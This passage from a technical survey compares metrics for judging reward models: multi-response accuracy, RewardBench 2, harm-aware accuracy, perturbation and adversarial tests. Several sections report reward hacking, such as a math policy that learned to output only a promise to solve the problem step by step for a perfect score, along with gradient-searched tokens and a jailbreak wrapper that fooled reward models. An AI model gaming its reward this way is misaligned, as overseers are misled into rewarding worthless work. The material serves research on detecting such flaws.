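| P | 10 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Q | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| S | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Model X swaps the two best responses, model Y swaps the two worst, and model Z puts the worst response in second place. The main metrics are:

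- One-against-many accuracy is the share of prompts on which the best response outscores all the others.
- The average over all pairs is ordinary pairwise accuracy, calculated on every pair that the list contains.
- A rank correlation compares the two complete rankings. Kendall's coefficient is the share of correctly ranked pairs minus the share of misranked ones, so without ties it equals twice the average over pairs, minus 1. Spearman's coefficient penalizes large displacements more.
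- Best-of-$k$ gold reward is the gold score of the response that the reward model picks from $k$ candidates.
- Margin-weighted accuracy counts each pair in proportion to the gap between its two gold scores.

| Metric | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-against-three accuracy | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Average over all six pairs | 83% | 83% | 67% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
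| Best-of-4 gold reward | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Best-of-2 gold reward, average | 8.7 | 8.0 | 6.5 |
| Margin-weighted accuracy | 97% | 85% | 59% |

Models X and Y each misrank one pair of neighbours, so they have the same average over pairs and the same rank correlation. Model Y does better on one-against-three accuracy because it puts P first. Model X does better on margin-weighted accuracy because it swaps two responses that are 1 point apart in gold score, while model Y swaps two that are 5 points apart. As in the five-response example, the best reward model depends on how many candidates it will choose from.

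Margin-weighted accuracy is best-of-2 gold reward on a different scale. Compared with a random choice, choosing the better response of a pair gains half the pair's gap in gold reward, and choosing the worse one loses the same amount. If $w$ is the margin-weighted accuracy, the normalised drop ratio for best-of-2 is therefore $2w - 1$, which is 0.94 for model X, 0.71 for model Y and 0.18 for model Z. The metric measures performance under very light selection, so a reward model that does well on it can still fail when $k$ is large.

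The metrics also need different labels. One-against-many accuracy needs only the best response to be labeled. The average over pairs and the rank correlations require a full ranking, while best-of-$k$ gold reward and margin weighting require gold scores.

### Why 90% on pairs is not 73% on four responses

If a reward model ranks 90% of pairs correctly and its errors are independent, it scores a correct response above three incorrect ones with probability $0.9^3$, or about 73%. But the three comparisons share the same correct response, so if the model scores that response too low, it may rank all three incorrect ones above it. The errors then fall on fewer prompts. When the scores of correct and incorrect responses are normally distributed with equal spread, 90% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 78% accuracy on one-against-three comparisons.

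Without such assumptions, the result can be anywhere from 70% to 90%. It is 90% if the three comparisons always fail together, and 70% if no two ever fail on the same prompt, for example because each prompt has at most one tempting wrong response. The two kinds of accuracy therefore measure partly different things, and neither can be calculated from the other alone.

### RewardBench 2's four-way format and Ties

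RewardBench 2 uses one correct response and three incorrect ones in five of its six domains. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Malik and colleagues collected the responses from 20 language models and from human writers, and checked them differently in each domain:

- For factuality, two language models had to agree on whether a response was accurate.
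- For precise instruction following, a program checked constraints such as answering without the letter "u".
- For mathematics, the team took a majority vote among the answers and then checked every example by hand.
- For safety, it used written criteria and human review to decide whether a response complied or refused appropriately.
- For focus, it obtained the incorrect responses by slightly altering the prompt, which produced answers that missed the original question.

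The top model in the published table scored 84.1 overall, with 98.4 on focus but only 66.3 on precise instruction following. If the comparisons were independent, a score of 66.3 would correspond to about 87% accuracy on pairs, so part of the apparent difficulty comes from the format.

The sixth domain, Ties, covers questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Its score depends on whether every correct answer outscores every incorrect one, and on whether the margin between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring correct answers.

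Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "violet" 4.2, and scores all the wrong answers below 2.0. It passes both tests. If it gave "violet" 2.1, it would still rank every answer correctly, but "red" would lead "violet" by 2.9 points, and "violet" would barely lead the wrong answers. Training on those scores would teach a policy to answer "red" and would do little to make it favor "violet" over a wrong answer.

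Unlike most benchmark tests, Ties uses the size of score differences. But it only compares these differences with each other, so shrinking all the scores by the same factor does not change the result, and Ties cannot detect the low reward variance that slows policy gradient training. The benchmark's final score is the plain average of its six domains, so each of the 102 Ties prompts counts almost five times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts.

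### Five responses per prompt

Wen and colleagues tested whether using more responses per prompt makes a metric more predictive. They used the same ten reward models and 90 proxy–gold pairs as in their main experiment, drew five responses to each prompt, and calculated several metrics. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the normalised drop ratio after optimization.

| Metric | Best-of-$n$ outcome | PPO outcome |
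|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on one pair per prompt | 0.635 | 0.642 |
| Accuracy on all ten pairs | 0.656 | 0.671 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.664 | 0.680 |
| Kendall correlation | 0.665 | 0.686 |
| Best-of-5 gold reward | 0.666 | 0.670 |
| Chatterjee's $\xi$ | 0.677 | 0.688 |
| Calibration error | 0.173 | 0.063 |

Apart from calibration error, the metrics that use five responses improve on the single pair by 0.02 to 0.05, which is no more than the single-pair result typically varies from one random test set to another. The results did become more stable. For best-of-$n$, the variation between test sets fell from 0.039 with one pair to 0.015 with all ten, which matters to a developer who will build only one test set.

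The differences among the five-response metrics are too small to justify choosing one over another. Kendall's coefficient and accuracy on all ten pairs contain the same information when there are no ties, yet their correlations with the PPO outcome differ by 0.015. That difference must come from ties, rounding or random sampling, and it is nearly as large as the differences between metrics that are distinct.

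Chatterjee's $\xi$ came out slightly ahead, but it gives the same score to a reward model that reverses the gold ranking as to one that reproduces it. To calculate $\xi$, one sorts the responses by gold score and adds up the jumps in proxy rank from each response to the next. These jumps are equally small for both reward models. This caused no problem in an experiment where every proxy was better than chance, but $\xi$ alone would not reveal a reward model that prefers bad responses.

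Calibration error measures how far ranking accuracy is from the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to score differences. A difference of 2 points implies an 88% chance of a correct ranking, so if only 80% of such pairs are correct, the error for that group is 8 percentage points. The weak correlation of calibration error is understandable, because doubling all the scores changes it but not the response that best-of-$n$ selects. A reward model that gives everything the same score and ranks pairs at chance is also perfectly calibrated.

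At least for best-of-$n$, the choice of test responses mattered more than their number. The original RewardBench pairs, with two responses per prompt, had a correlation of 0.75 with the best-of-$n$ outcome, higher than that of any metric in the table. For PPO, the five-response metrics had higher correlations than the original pairs, whose correlation was 0.61.

### More responses or more prompts

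Five responses take more work to score than two, so Wen and colleagues also held the total number of responses fixed. Adding responses to each prompt was then generally more useful than adding prompts, although the advantage shrank as the test set grew. One reason is that more responses per prompt give more pairs to compare. A set of 1,000 responses gives 500 pairs with two responses to each of 500 prompts, but 2,000 pairs with five responses to each of 200 prompts. The result also held when the team replaced the policy with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

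Extra responses per prompt help less if the limit is the number of human judgements. The team simulated annotators who compared two responses at a time, and used a sorting procedure to rank the responses from their answers. The annotators picked the better response 73% of the time when the gold scores differed by 0.5, and 88% of the time when they differed by 1. For the same number of judgements, extra responses still improved the correlation with the best-of-$n$ outcome, but on a small budget the benefit soon faded as the number per prompt grew. Extra responses gave no significant advantage for PPO.

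The effort of sorting responses helps to explain this. Ranking five responses takes up to seven comparisons even with the most efficient method, so 7,000 comparisons cover 7,000 prompts with two responses each, or about 1,000 prompts with five. The second option yields 10,000 pairs, only 1.4 times as many, and a single mistaken judgement can put several of them in the wrong order. Adding responses is thus most worthwhile when a program or an existing gold model supplies the labels.

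All these outcomes come from gold reward models. The team behind the PPE benchmark compared several metrics with human votes on trained policies instead.

### Sixteen benchmark designs

Kim and colleagues proposed $\gamma$, the normalized area between the gold curves for gold and proxy selection. To find a benchmark that estimates $\gamma$ with less computation, they built 16 designs from the MATH500 problems, varying the sources and numbers of correct and wrong solutions and the scoring rule. They then measured how well the scores of 14 reward models on each design predicted $\gamma$.

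The table shows eight of the designs for the MetaMATH-Mistral-7B policy, with $\gamma$ calculated from checked answers. "Varied" means the solutions came from different language models. The last column, calculated from the published results, gives each design's $r^2$ with the PPO outcome across the ten reward models that the team used in PPO.

| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Scoring rule | $r^2$ with $\gamma$ | $r^2$ with PPO |
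|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, human | 1, GPT-4 without RLHF | Single pair | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3 style variants from GPT-4o | Correct above all wrong | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 1, varied | Single pair | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 3, varied | Correct above all wrong | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, varied | Correct above all wrong | 0.94 | 0.67 |
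| 1, rewritten by GPT-4o | 9, varied | Average over pairs | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 3, varied | 3, varied | All correct above all wrong | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| 3, varied | 3, varied | Average over pairs | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The first row uses the format of the mathematics section in the original RewardBench, where human and machine-written solutions differ in style and average 219 and 407 tokens, respectively. Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, which had the worst $\gamma$ of the 14 reward models, scored 95.1% on this format but only 20.2% after GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the second-best $\gamma$, scored 66.4% on the original format.

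In the cleanest comparison, which kept the same single wrong solution from varied models, replacing the human solution with a rewritten one raised the $r^2$ with $\gamma$ from 0.25 to 0.82. Variety among the wrong solutions also mattered. Taking them all from one language model gave $r^2$ values between 0.50 and 0.75, depending on the model. Three stylistic versions of one wrong solution were much less useful than three different wrong solutions, despite the equal number of comparisons. The format with nine varied wrong solutions, which RewardMATH also uses, was among the most predictive of $\gamma$.

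The designs closest to $\gamma$ did not predict PPO outcomes best. With three correct and three wrong solutions, the strict rule was closer to $\gamma$, but the average over pairs predicted the PPO outcome better. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO needs a stable learning signal more than a perfect ranking, and results like these led them to warn against designing a benchmark solely to match $\gamma$. The strict rule also discards information, because a reward model that gets eight of the nine comparisons right scores the same on that problem as one that gets none right.

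The evidence for this caution is weak, however. For the second policy, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the $r^2$ with PPO, calculated from the published results, is 0.82 for the average over pairs and 0.78 for the strict rule. With nine or ten reward models, neither gap is large enough to establish that one rule is better. The evidence for a difference between the top two rows and the rest of the table is much stronger.

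The team also tested sets of three correct and three wrong responses in code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. For code, the new test predicted the outcome better than RewardBench and RM-Bench, another pairwise benchmark. For safety, its Spearman correlation with the outcome exceeded 0.6, but the linear relation was not statistically significant. A language model judged the safety outcome from responses to only 200 prompts.

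### Ranking errors that do no harm in training

All the metrics so far treat a wrong ranking as a fault, and differ only in how much it counts. Shang and colleagues developed harm-aware accuracy, published in April 2026, from a theory of how individual errors affect policy gradient training. They analyse a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. If the responses share no features, training changes the logit of response $y$, the number that determines its probability, at the rate

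$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the response, $r(y)$ is its proxy score and $\bar r$ is the average proxy score of the policy's responses. Training therefore pushes up responses that score above average, and pushes hardest on those the policy already writes often. This leads to five kinds of error.

| Error | Effect on gold reward |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Harmful: can cause reward hacking |
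| A bad response, initially more likely than the best one, scores above average but below the best | Harmful: can stall training |
| A response gets a wrong score that is below the policy's initial average | Usually harmless |
| A very improbable response gets a wrong score | Harmless for a limited training time |
| A mediocre response, initially more likely than the best one, gets a low score | Can be helpful |

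The last row covers the earlier simulation in which training stalled on a mediocre response. The formula shows why this happens. Suppose the policy writes a mediocre response 20% of the time and the best one 0.1% of the time, and their correct scores are 0.5 and 1.5 above the average. The mediocre response's logit then grows at a rate of 0.1, and the best response's at 0.0015. The policy therefore settles on the mediocre response first, unless the reward model wrongly gives that response a low score.

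Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. Let $p$ be the initial probability of the best response. Reaching near-optimal quality takes time at most proportional to $1/p$ with the wrong score and at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$ with the correct score. The guaranteed ratio of the second time to the first grows slowly as $p$ shrinks and, ignoring constants, reaches 10 only when $p$ is $10^{-13}$.

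The result also depends on how similar the responses are. Learning the mediocre response can help the policy learn the best one if the two share features, but if their features conflict, the policy may never reach the best response.

The theory has some support from real language models. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two added constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a point only for meeting both. If the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, the half-point reward could lead it to learn only the easier one. The stricter reward could teach both, though in the main example the model learned neither in about half of the runs. For some other pairs of constraints, the half-point reward worked well and the stricter reward failed.

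### How harm-aware accuracy works

The gold score of every possible response is unknown in practice, so the metric can't identify all five kinds of error. It forgives a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. For a preferred response $y^+$ and rejected responses $y_1^-, \dots, y_K^-$, an example counts as correct if

$$\max_k r(x, y_k^-) < \max\big\{ r(x, y^+),\; \bar r(x) \big\}.$$

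In the experiments, the average $\bar r(x)$ comes from ten responses that the starting policy writes to the prompt.

Suppose the policy's average proxy score equals the average for the four responses in the list. Model Y misranks R and S, but it scores them 1 and 2, both below its average of 4.5, so harm-aware accuracy does not count the error and model Y gets 100%. Model X scores Q at 8 and P at 7, with an average of 5. Training could push the policy towards Q, so this error counts and model X stays at 83%. Model Z scores S at 6, above its average of 5.25, so both of its errors also count.

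A metric that forgives errors in this way may still count an example as correct when the reward model scores an excellent preferred response below average, even though training will then push the policy away from that response. The metric also becomes uninformative if the test responses are much worse than what the policy writes, because a reward model can then get a perfect score by rating them all below average, whatever their order.

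A weighted version gives less weight to examples whose responses the policy is unlikely to write. For each response, it takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which adjusts for length. An example's weight is the product of these means across its responses, rescaled so that all the weights sum to 1. If one pair of responses has means of 0.6 and 0.5, and another has 0.4 and 0.3, the products are 0.30 and 0.12, so the first pair counts 2.5 times as much. Using the probability of the whole response instead would give long responses almost no weight, but the theory concerns that probability, so the adjusted weights follow it only loosely.

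### How much the correlation improved

Shang and colleagues trained four small language models against 13 reward models with RLOO, the policy gradient method that Razin and colleagues also used. ArmoRM supplied the gold scores, and every result is the average of three runs. The table covers three of the four language models, with figures calculated from the rounded published results. All correlations are Spearman correlations with the gain in gold reward. The loss is the share of the best available gain that a developer would miss by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy or harm-aware accuracy.

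| Policy | Correlation, accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, accuracy | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | About 0.4 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |

Harm-aware accuracy did better for both Llama policies, but for OLMo it hardly changed the correlation and led to a worse choice. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none of these does. The losses are also weaker evidence than they look, because the same reward model, GRM-Llama3.2-3B, had the highest harm-aware accuracy for all three policies and happened to be the best choice for two of them.

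Neither accuracy nor harm-aware accuracy predicted the one severe failure. Training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct against InternLM2-1.8B lowered gold reward by 1.95, while the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. Yet InternLM2-1.8B ranked in the middle of the 13 on both metrics. For OLMo, the same reward model produced the largest gain. Harm-aware accuracy takes the policy into account, but evidently not whatever made the results differ between Llama and OLMo.

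Weighting by probability did not help consistently. Shang and colleagues conclude that improbable test responses are not the main reason accuracy predicts poorly in this setting. Alternatively, the length-adjusted weights may not identify the improbable responses well enough.

The choice of prompts mattered more than the choice of formula. The figures above come from prompts used in training. When the team calculated the same metrics on RewardBench 2, with the preferences relabelled by ArmoRM, the correlations were negative and the losses high. RM-Gemma-2B, for example, ranked last on RewardBench 2 but gave the second-largest gain for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The team suggests that rankings contain too little information about the gold reward, and that benchmarks lack many of the prompts and responses that matter in training.

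## Sensitivity to changes in wording, style and format

A perturbation test adds cases that a benchmark lacks by editing its existing prompts or responses in a known way, then compares the reward model's scores before and after the edit. It needs no policy training. It often needs no new labels either, because the kind of edit determines whether and how the score should change.

### Three kinds of edit and four measures

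- Some edits preserve meaning, such as a paraphrase of a correct answer. The score should stay about the same.
- Some edits preserve the ranking, such as quotation marks around both responses in a pair. Both responses may get worse, but their order should not change.
- Some edits damage correctness, such as a false assumption inserted into a proof. The score should fall.

The simplest measure is the score change, the score after the edit minus the score before it. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the reward model's scores gives a standardized change. The flip rate is the share of pairs whose order the edit reverses. Accuracy lost is the pairwise accuracy before the edit minus that after it.

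Raw score changes are not comparable across reward models because each model has its own scale. Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, and an edit shifts each score by an independent normal amount with mean zero and standard deviation $c$. The flip rate is then $\arctan(c/s)/\pi$, which depends only on $c/s$. The three scorers below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B | Constant scorer |
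|---|---|---|---|
| Typical score change ($c$) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Spread of scores ($s$) | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Change divided by spread | 0.8 | 0.2 | Undefined |
| Rankings flipped | 21% | 6% | 0% |

Model A has the smaller raw change but flips more than three times as many rankings as model B. The constant scorer gives every response the same score, so no edit can change its scores or rankings, and its accuracy stays at chance. The only edit tests it fails are those where the edit makes a response less correct and the score should fall. Invariance is therefore informative only alongside accuracy or a test with such edits.

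Accuracy can fall by much less than the flip rate. If an edit turns 15 of 100 rankings from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right, the flip rate is 25%, but accuracy falls by only 5 percentage points.

Real models can also be stable without being accurate. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that judge whether a robot has followed an instruction. Under one kind of rewording, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Scout switched their verdicts between success and failure on more than half of the robot's trajectories. Other models gave stable verdicts that were systematically wrong.

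### Edits that change more than intended

Researchers often use a language model to make the edits, and it may also change features they didn't ask it to change. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text and found that it nearly always corrected typos too. The measured score change then includes the effect of correcting the typos.

Rewriting a text twice can separate the effect of one attribute from other changes the rewriting makes. Suppose a reward model gives a negative film review with typos a score of 2.0. Rewriting the review to be positive also removes the typos and raises the score to 3.5, so the 1.5-point increase reflects both changes. Rewriting that version back to negative gives a score of 2.5, because the typos are still gone. The two rewrites differ by 1.0, which is the effect of sentiment alone.

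This works if the unintended changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of sentiment. It would fail if, for example, the language model added detail only when making a review positive.

### reWordBench

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied three families of transformations, 28 in total, to RewardBench pairs. Controlled transformations use fixed templates, such as extra spaces around punctuation. Naturalistic ones imitate noise in real text, such as typos, paraphrases and speech recognition errors. Targeted ones apply only to code, mathematics or safety prompts. The team tested seven reward models that output scores and three generative judges, all near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024.

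Some edits had little effect. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered no model's accuracy by more than 2 points. The table lists one large drop in accuracy for each of seven other edits.

| Edit | Reward model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "# bad" after each line of the correct program, "# good" after each line of the wrong one | GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 96% | 10% |
| A jailbreak (text urging the model to ignore its safety rules) around the prompt | Self-taught-evaluator-70B | 91% | 8% |
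| Each program followed by the other one, which never runs | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93% | 15% |
| Prompt in a cipher that shifts letters by two places | GRM-Llama3-8B | 92% | 19% |
| Letters replaced by identical-looking ones | GRM-Llama3-8B | 90% | 51% |
| Answer formats of the two solutions swapped | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 95% | 73% |
| Paraphrase | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 91% | 75% |

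These drops in accuracy have different causes. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading, so the drop after swapping these formats suggests that the model had partly learned to prefer the boxed format. The cipher tests a model's ability to decode text as much as its robustness, and the instruction that *reWordBench* prints for it wrongly describes a shift of 13 places. The comments are misleading only when they differ between the two programs. With "# bad" on every line of both, GRM-Llama3.2-3B still ranked 90% of pairs correctly.

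Adding "# bad" to both programs raised QRM-Llama3.1-8B's accuracy from 70% to 91%, so at least a fifth of its rankings must have flipped, even though its accuracy loss is negative. The order of the reward models also changed, and the score-based model that was most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations.

Wu and colleagues then tested whether a less sensitive reward model produces better responses. They trained one reward model normally and another with a penalty on the difference between a response's score and that of its paraphrase. If $s$ is the labelled score and $\tilde y$ the paraphrase of response $y$, the second model minimized the average of

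$$\big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + 10\,\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2.$$

On hard chat, the edits lowered the normal model's accuracy from 70.6% to 54.1%, and the penalized model's from 66.4% to 57.7%. The benefit extended beyond paraphrases to edits the model had not trained on. However, the penalized model was less accurate than the normal model on the original pairs in all four RewardBench sections.

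Each reward model was used to pick the best of 64 responses, and a policy was also fine-tuned on the selected responses. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, the penalized reward model won most comparisons in every setting, with win rates of up to 59%. Among responses of nearly equal length, it won 58% and 57% of comparisons in two best-of-64 tests and 52% after fine-tuning. These length-matched samples contained only 100 to 250 comparisons, so the standard errors are 3 to 5 points, and the 52% could easily be chance.

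Here, sensitivity to edits predicted the better reward model and ordinary accuracy did not. But the comparison covers only two reward models, and the judge was also the model that wrote the training paraphrases, so the same biases may have influenced both the paraphrases and the judgments. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) also report gains on both reWordBench and best-of-$n$. They trained on pairs in which an edit had improved or damaged a response, and on pairs that should tie because both responses answered a question other than the one asked. Their reward model also became more accurate on RewardBench, so we cannot separate the effect of lower sensitivity from that of higher accuracy.

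### Reward Auditor's statistical test

A drop in accuracy on a small test set may be chance. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned perturbation results into a hypothesis test. They use the confidence that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the correct ranking, which can fall even if the ranking stays the same. The test has four steps:

1. For each pair, calculate the confidence before the edit minus the confidence after it.
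2. Divide the mean of these differences by their standard deviation. This is the effect size, and multiplying it by the square root of the number of pairs gives the test statistic.
3. Randomly reverse the signs of the differences and recalculate the statistic. Repeat this $B$ times to see what chance alone would produce.
4. Count the random results that are at least as large as the real one. If there are $k$ of them, the p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$.

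If four of 999 random repetitions give a result at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.005. A reward model fails if the p-value is below a chosen threshold and the effect size exceeds a user-set margin. Ten independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so the framework also includes a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the failures.

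Zang and colleagues applied ten edits to chat pairs from RM-Bench and tested 26 reward models. The counts below come from their published results and use the 5% level with no margin.

| Edit | Part edited | Models that fail | Largest effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks for emphasis | Prompt | 2 | 0.31 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 | 0.25 |
| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 | 0.51 |
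| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 | 0.53 |
| Typos | Prompt | 11 | 0.39 |
| Longer version | Response | 4 | 0.77 |
| Markdown structure | Response | 9 | 0.91 |
| Synonyms | Response | 20 | 0.45 |
| Translation | Response | 22 | 0.74 |
| Translation with Markdown structure | Response | 11 | 0.70 |

*Reward Auditor* states in its text that 21 of the 26 models fail on both prompt and response edits, but its detailed results show that 15 fail on both, seven fail only on response edits and four pass everything. Translation causes the most failures, but it is a doubtful test of robustness because someone who asks a question in English may reasonably prefer an answer in English.

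The effect size measures how consistent a drop in confidence is, not how large. A drop of 0.01 on every pair, with a standard deviation of 0.005, has an effect size of 2, while an average drop of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40 has an effect size of 0.25. The test detects only drops in confidence, so Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B passes on Markdown structure with an effect size of −0.49, although the format clearly affects its scores. Confidence also depends on the score scale. If an edit halves a score difference from 2 to 1, confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73, but if all scores were ten times as large, it would stay at almost exactly 1.

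To check the link with training, the team chose five reward models with low risk on this test and five with high risk. They used PPO to train two policies against each reward model, one normally and one with the same kinds of edits applied to the prompts and responses. GPT-5 then judged the two policies against each other, and the second policy's win rate had a Spearman correlation of −0.88 with the measured risk.

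Much of that correlation comes from choosing extreme groups. If every low-risk model did better than every high-risk one but the order within each group was random, the correlation would still average −0.76. The win rate compares two policies trained against the same reward model, so it measures the harm these edits do during training. It does not show which reward model gives the best policy, or whether a policy would exploit the sensitivity under ordinary training.

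### Edits, searched attacks and reinforcement learning

*Reward Under Attack* ran three tests on process reward models for mathematics, each requiring more resources than the last. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) estimates the chance of success after each step, so the last step's score serves as the solution's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to detect the first mistake, so the lowest step score serves as the solution's score.

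The first test applied eight edits to mathematics solutions. GPT-4o made and checked the edits, and people reviewed the cases with the largest score changes. The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Desired result | Qwen-7B | Skywork-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | No change | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | No change | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | No change | −0.01 | −0.04 |
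| Reordering within a step | No change | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Solution paired with another question | Fall | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | Fall | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added | Fall | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | Fall | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in style barely affected Skywork's and Qwen's scores, but neither model reliably gave damaged text a lower score. The results for mismatched questions are inconsistent. According to the paper's text, Skywork's score usually falls by about 0.8 and Qwen's hardly changes, but the averages show a larger fall for Qwen.

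In the second test, the team searched for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions when inserted into them. The search used the reward model's gradients, which show how each change in the input affects the score. The team ran the search on eight solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, then tried the tokens on eight solutions from the 2025 competition. For Skywork-1.5B, the tokens raised the average score on the 2025 solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. Many of the tokens were connecting words such as "Therefore".

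The third test used reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 2024 problems with GRPO, a policy gradient method that compares several responses to the same prompt. The process reward model's score was the only reward.

| Reward model | Style edits | Searched tokens, score on 2024 solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | Not tested | 0.24 to 0.95 | Score above 0.8, accuracy at most 3–4% |
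| Skywork-7B | Changes of 0.04 or less | 0.29 to 0.35 | Not tested |
| Qwen-7B | Changes of 0.03 or less | 0.66 to 0.44 | Score 1.0, accuracy 0% |

Only Qwen-7B went through all three tests, and its good results on the first two did not predict the third. Changes in style barely affected its scores, and the token search failed to raise them. But within 100 training steps, the policy trained against it learned to answer every problem with a one-sentence promise to solve it step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is high.

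None of the eight edits removed most of the solution, so the first test could not have found this exploit directly. The small drop after removing the question was perhaps a hint, since it showed that Qwen could give a high score to text that answered no particular question. The failed search was also weak evidence of robustness because it inserted tokens into existing flawed solutions, while reinforcement learning could replace the whole solution. The search did predict the failure of Skywork-1.5B, but reinforcement learning exploited both reward models, so the search did not distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one.

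The training setup made exploitation likely because the policy could solve almost none of these problems and so had little chance of earning reward with correct answers. The study is therefore better evidence about whether a flaw exists than about how often a policy would find it in ordinary training.

Edits were more informative after training. Rephrasing solutions from the policy trained against Skywork-1.5B lowered their average score on the 2025 problems from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain from training depended on wording. The rest remained after rephrasing, but it was not real improvement either, because accuracy had stayed near zero.

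Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the larger Skywork model's scores by only 0.02 on average. The two measurements use different model sizes and problems, but they suggest that a reward model can look insensitive to rephrasing on ordinary text and still be sensitive to the wording that a policy learns.

### When a policy can exploit a sensitivity

A reward model has a weakness if its score changes when an edit preserves meaning. A policy gains from this weakness only if the edit raises the score and the policy can produce the edited text. Both conditions matter because the best policy under a KL penalty weights each response's probability under the reference policy by $\exp(r/\tau)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ is the penalty coefficient. With $\tau = 0.2$, if a feature is otherwise unrelated to the score, its odds are multiplied by about 148 when it adds 1 point and divided by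 about 148 when it subtracts 1 point.

| Effect on score | Share of responses with the feature before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 30% | 98% |
| +1 | 1% | 60% |
| +1 | 1 in a million | 0.015% |
| −1 | 30% | 0.3% |

Many edits in these benchmarks fail one of the conditions. A policy cannot add typos, ciphers or web links to the user's prompt. Sensitivity to such edits makes the reward less reliable on unusual prompts, but the policy cannot learn to exploit it. A policy could use letters from another alphabet in its response, but it almost never does.

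A test can also miss an exploitable weakness if it edits both responses in a pair. If a reward model adds a point for bold text, putting both responses in bold leaves their order unchanged, but a policy can still gain the point by using bold. Comparing a response with its own edited version can reveal this weakness. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison with 200 pairs for each of several formats. The reward model FsfairX preferred the version with bold text in 95.5% of pairs but the version with emojis in only 15%. It is sensitive to both formats, but it would tend to reward a policy for adding bold text and removing emojis.

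Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model's format preference carries over to a policy trained with it. They removed all responses with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, then added pairs that favoured one of these formats. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model preferred lists in 77.5% of edited pairs, up from 51%. They then used several such reward models to label a Llama-3-8B policy's own responses, and trained the policy on the best and worst of five. With every reward model, the policy used more bold text and lists than before. It already used both formats often, which made them easy to reinforce.

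The increase also occurred with the reward model trained without the added pairs, which had shown almost no preference for lists in the edit test. So a policy can adopt a feature that the reward model does not reward in itself. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) demonstrates one way this happens, using a policy whose responses containing the keyword "AI" were systematically better than its others. Four reward models showed no bias between responses that differed only in the keyword, but in best-of-$n$ sampling they gave higher average scores to responses that contained it, because those responses were better in other ways.

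Best-of-$n$ selection can make a feature more common because the reward model favours something that comes with it. An edit test holds everything else fixed, so it cannot detect this. A developer can find features that become more common by comparing how often they appear in the selected responses and in the whole pool. An edit test then helps to show whether the reward model favours the feature itself or something that comes with it.

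## Adversarial success rates

An adversarial test searches for any response that the reward model misjudges, whereas a perturbation test applies edits that researchers chose in advance. The adversarial success rate is the share of attempts in which the reward model scores a response high and the gold signal scores it low. The gold signal is needed because a response may deserve its high score.

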